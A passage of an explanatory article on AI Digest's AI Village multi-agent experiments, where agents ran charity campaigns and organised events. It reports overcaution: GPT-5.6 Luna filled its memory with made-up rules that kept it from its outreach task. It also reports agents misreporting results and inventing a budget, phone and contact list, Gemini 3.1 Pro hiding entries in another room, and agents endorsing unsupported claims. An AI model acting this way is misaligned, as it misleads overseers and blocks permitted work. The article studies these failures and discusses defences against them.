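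They also overestimated what repetition could prove. In their post of 9 April, they argued that people would trust the total more if they saw the same data on GitHub, Dev.to, X and two sites for AI agents. But the same agents had put it in all five places, so the copies together were weaker evidence than the link to Every.org. Jamshidi warns that even agreement between different agents is an unreliable sign that they are right, and here there was only one set of data.

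Claude Opus 4.7, which joined the campaign in its last days, wrote 33 posts, mostly about verification, and retracted several of its own claims. "Third retraction in four days. Same failure mode" became a recurring headline. Publishing the retractions was better than leaving the errors online, but Opus 4.7 was evidently still posting before it checked. Kozobarich adds that the agents worked harder to prove their honesty than to find donors.

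### Approval for outreach

On 14 April 2026, AI Digest gave the agents a tool for requesting exceptions to the December 2025 ban on unsolicited email. An agent names the recipient and submits the text of the email, and the staff approve or refuse it. A bug in the tool lost all the requests made that first day.

The approval rule limits how many people a false claim can reach, but Binksmith's stated criterion is whether the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Staff may notice a false statement, but they would have to check each claim to be sure. According to AI Digest, in the autumn of 2026 DeepSeek-V3.2 decided not to send an email that had already been approved because it noticed that the text overstated a claim. Replies to people who write first and messages to AIs outside the Village don't need approval.

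Some newer agents restrict themselves more than AI Digest asks. GPT-5.6 Luna's goal in the summer of 2026 was outreach to other AI agents, but it filled its memory with its own rules against bothering or messaging anyone. Following such rules would keep an agent from misleading anyone outside the Village, but would also keep it from doing its job.

### Working without the group

False claims can't spread between agents that don't communicate. But when AI Digest reran its August 2025 games competition without a shared chat, the agents also lost the benefit of copying one another. In the original competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before it followed Claude Opus 4 to 2048, a number puzzle. Sonnet's best score there was 3,076, slightly above Opus 4's 3,036.

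Agents also copied bad choices. Grok 4 briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, which GPT-5 played all week without coming close to a win. Whether copying helped therefore depended on which agent was copied, and this was harder to judge when agents misreported their own results.

The rerun shows what agents lose without a chat, but Tekofsky gives no scores or error counts for it, so it provides little evidence of how many false claims they avoid. Isolation would not have stopped o3 from inventing things, but it would have confined the search for the contact list to o3, which would have taken perhaps eight agent-hours instead of 32.

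AI Digest has also given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The group used several times as much computing, so this result suggests that the time lost to confusion and duplicated work roughly cancelled out what the extra agents contributed. But Tekofsky does not say which models or goals AI Digest tested, and a few runs can't establish how often a single agent would do as well.

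A lone agent also has no colleagues to correct it. On its own, o3 could have kept its invented vote result until a viewer objected, and DeepSeek might have gone on counting GitHub comments that nobody could find. In August 2026, AI Digest suggested that a mixed group might resist some forms of cheating because agents catch one another, but it has not tested the idea.

The two chat rooms let the most capable agents work without distraction from older ones, but agents in either room can still search the full history. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro used that search to read about a problem in the other room and hid two spam entries there while the agent responsible was paused.

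### GPT-5.2 and o3's failures

Tekofsky's review of 2025 contrasts o3, which invented a phone and a budget and often abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, with GPT-5.2, which had done none of this. The review appeared on 2 February, according to the newsletter archive of AI Village (2026), less than two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. That would have been long enough to notice similar behaviour, since o3 had invented a budget within about a month of joining, but GPT-5.2's early goals gave it few reasons to need a phone or money.

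The claim about abandoned goals looks weaker. In January 2026 the agents were supposed to elect a leader, but AI Digest later wrote that "all the GPT agents ran off" to form an infrastructure team for the election. If GPT-5.2 was among them, it had shown at least a mild form of o3's habit before the review came out.

Game results offer another comparison between older and newer models. In August 2025, seven agents won no games in a week. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 alone with twelve wins in four days in June 2026. Those wins would need checking before they could count as evidence of more honest reporting, because the machine-written summary for 2025 listed wins that had not happened.

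### The second event

A better test came on 8 June 2026, when AI Digest asked four newer agents to organise an event in San Francisco. They were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5 joined them on the second day but could not attend the event. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) includes a detailed machine-written account, which allows this comparison:

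| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from goal to event | 33 days | 5 days |
| Venue | A public park, after a 26-day search | A rented hall, chosen on the first day |
| Money | None; o3 invented a budget | Paid venue and supplies |
| Human organiser | None until the day before | Larissa Schiavo, from the first day |
| Means of finding guests | Tweets and an invented contact list | AI Digest's newsletter and an RSVP page |
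| Known sign-ups | 8, two days before | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

No invented contacts, venues or sign-ups appear in the account. Schiavo offered the agents two real venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose. The RSVP page counted the sign-ups, so the agents didn't have to report the number from memory. The low turnout, about a fifth of those who signed up, doesn't make the sign-ups false.

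This is encouraging, but the newer agents had a much easier task. In 2025, o3 invented a budget, a phone and an audience. In 2026 the agents had little need to invent these, because they had money, a person who could make calls and run errands, and a newsletter with real subscribers. A fairer test would give newer agents the original task, without Schiavo or the newsletter, and see what they do when nobody answers their emails.

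The agents handled some facts more carefully than their predecessors had. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the wrong address went onto the flyers. Fable 5 went through the plans as a shy, non-technical guest and found outdated times on a sign and a station where such a guest would get stuck. Before the doors opened, Gemini 3.5 Flash hid all twelve test entries that the agents had posted on a public message wall.

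On the night itself, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera without identifying it. Gemini 3.5 Flash took it for a utility knife, GPT-5.5 for a strap or a piece of cloth, and Opus 4.8 for a blank white rectangle. None of the three said that it could not tell, so newer models still sometimes answer without enough evidence. But they did not adopt one another's answers, and the audience could tell from the disagreement that at least two of them were wrong.

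### The pause and the frozen number

In the other chat room, eleven agents had a different goal that week: "Surprise each other!" Claude Opus 4.5 was publishing numbered pieces of text that the agents called fragments. It published its 44th of the day at 12:21 p.m. on 8 June and then stopped. As the pause grew to 277 minutes, the others calculated that it was 12.5 times the previous record and decided the silence was intentional. One website from that week describes a "historic architectural shift" towards treating gaps as a source of resilience.

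The next morning they calculated that the pause had lasted 57.2 times as long as the record. But the Village normally stops overnight, so no agent would have been running for much of that time, and this precise figure had little to do with anything Opus 4.5 had decided.

The agents reached a similar conclusion about the event. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the number 360 into a file that was supposed to record minutes. The event lasted 180 minutes, and the agents celebrated a "2.000×" convergence when it ended. Gemini had fixed the 360 in advance and the closing time was already published, so the ratio was almost certain to come out that way.

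DeepSeek-V3.2 built a theory of the Village's hidden architecture, partly because its typed commands kept returning an error code. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 supplied SHA-256 hashes as verification. Unlike o3's hashes of missing files, these may all have been correct, but even a correct hash can't show that a theory in the file is true. GPT-5.2 may have avoided inventing things as o3 did and still made DeepSeek-V3.2's doubtful theory look better supported.

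Some of this was probably play, since surprising one another was part of the agents' goal, and they also wrote poems and bestiaries. The machine-written summary is also exaggerated, crediting the 2.000× ratio with "mathematical perfection". The episode is therefore weaker evidence of sincere false belief than the supposed hacking of Opus 4.5 that August. But it shows that newer agents can elaborate on one another's claims without anyone asking what the numbers mean.

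Agents differ in how readily they go along with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to support DeepSeek's attempt to impose a fictional performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Opus 4.7 immediately accepted GPT-5.5's inadequate plan for training a leader for the agents. AI Digest suspects that Opus 4.7's memory had primed it to seek consensus, so a newer model may still be agreeable because of the notes it has written to itself.

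Newer models can also distort a sensible note when they shorten their memory. During the 2026 charity campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on some discussion threads were only repeating themselves, and it listed those threads as ones to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it recast the list as a defence against "context collapse within the simulation".

### The Gradient Institute's recommendations

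Reid and colleagues, of the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, use the contact list as an example in their August 2026 report. They call the underlying problem "shared-understanding drift", in which a group's shared facts and conventions gradually separate from reality even though each agent reasons sensibly from what it has. They recommend two main defences:

- Agents should periodically recheck the facts they rely on against a source outside the group.
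- Shared documents should show whether an agent generated their contents or somebody verified them, and agents should give more weight to the verified ones.

The Village has not tested these measures systematically, but the charity campaign comes close to a test of the first. The agents took their donation totals from an outside platform, and these were correct, but the previous year's total came from one agent's page and was wrong. Noting the source of that figure, for example as "from Sonnet's page", would also have suggested that it might not cover the whole Village.

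The second defence depends on who applies the label. If agents can mark their own documents as verified, a false report of a check will produce a false label. DeepSeek keeps a public log of its own corrections, and each entry cites a comment, a time, a link and a hash. These details make the entries easier to check, but another agent still has to open the link.

Reid and colleagues also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass information through a form with fixed fields. In their example, a booking agent stops if the departure airport field is empty, when it might otherwise have guessed. A form for requests to use the contact list could have required a link to the file and the number of addresses in it. o3 might have invented either entry, but a program could have checked them by opening the link and counting the rows.

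They are more doubtful about mixing models from different companies. The argument for mixing is that similar models tend to share mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A group with more varied training should have fewer errors in common, so one agent is more likely to notice what another has missed.

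But this helps only if the agents judge a claim separately. In June 2025, o3 made a mistake about a contact list, and the other three agents adopted it. The agents that spent four days looking for the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but o3 had already told them in their shared chat that it existed. For group decisions, Reid and colleagues suggest that agents answer before they see one another's answers, which would let their differences affect the result.
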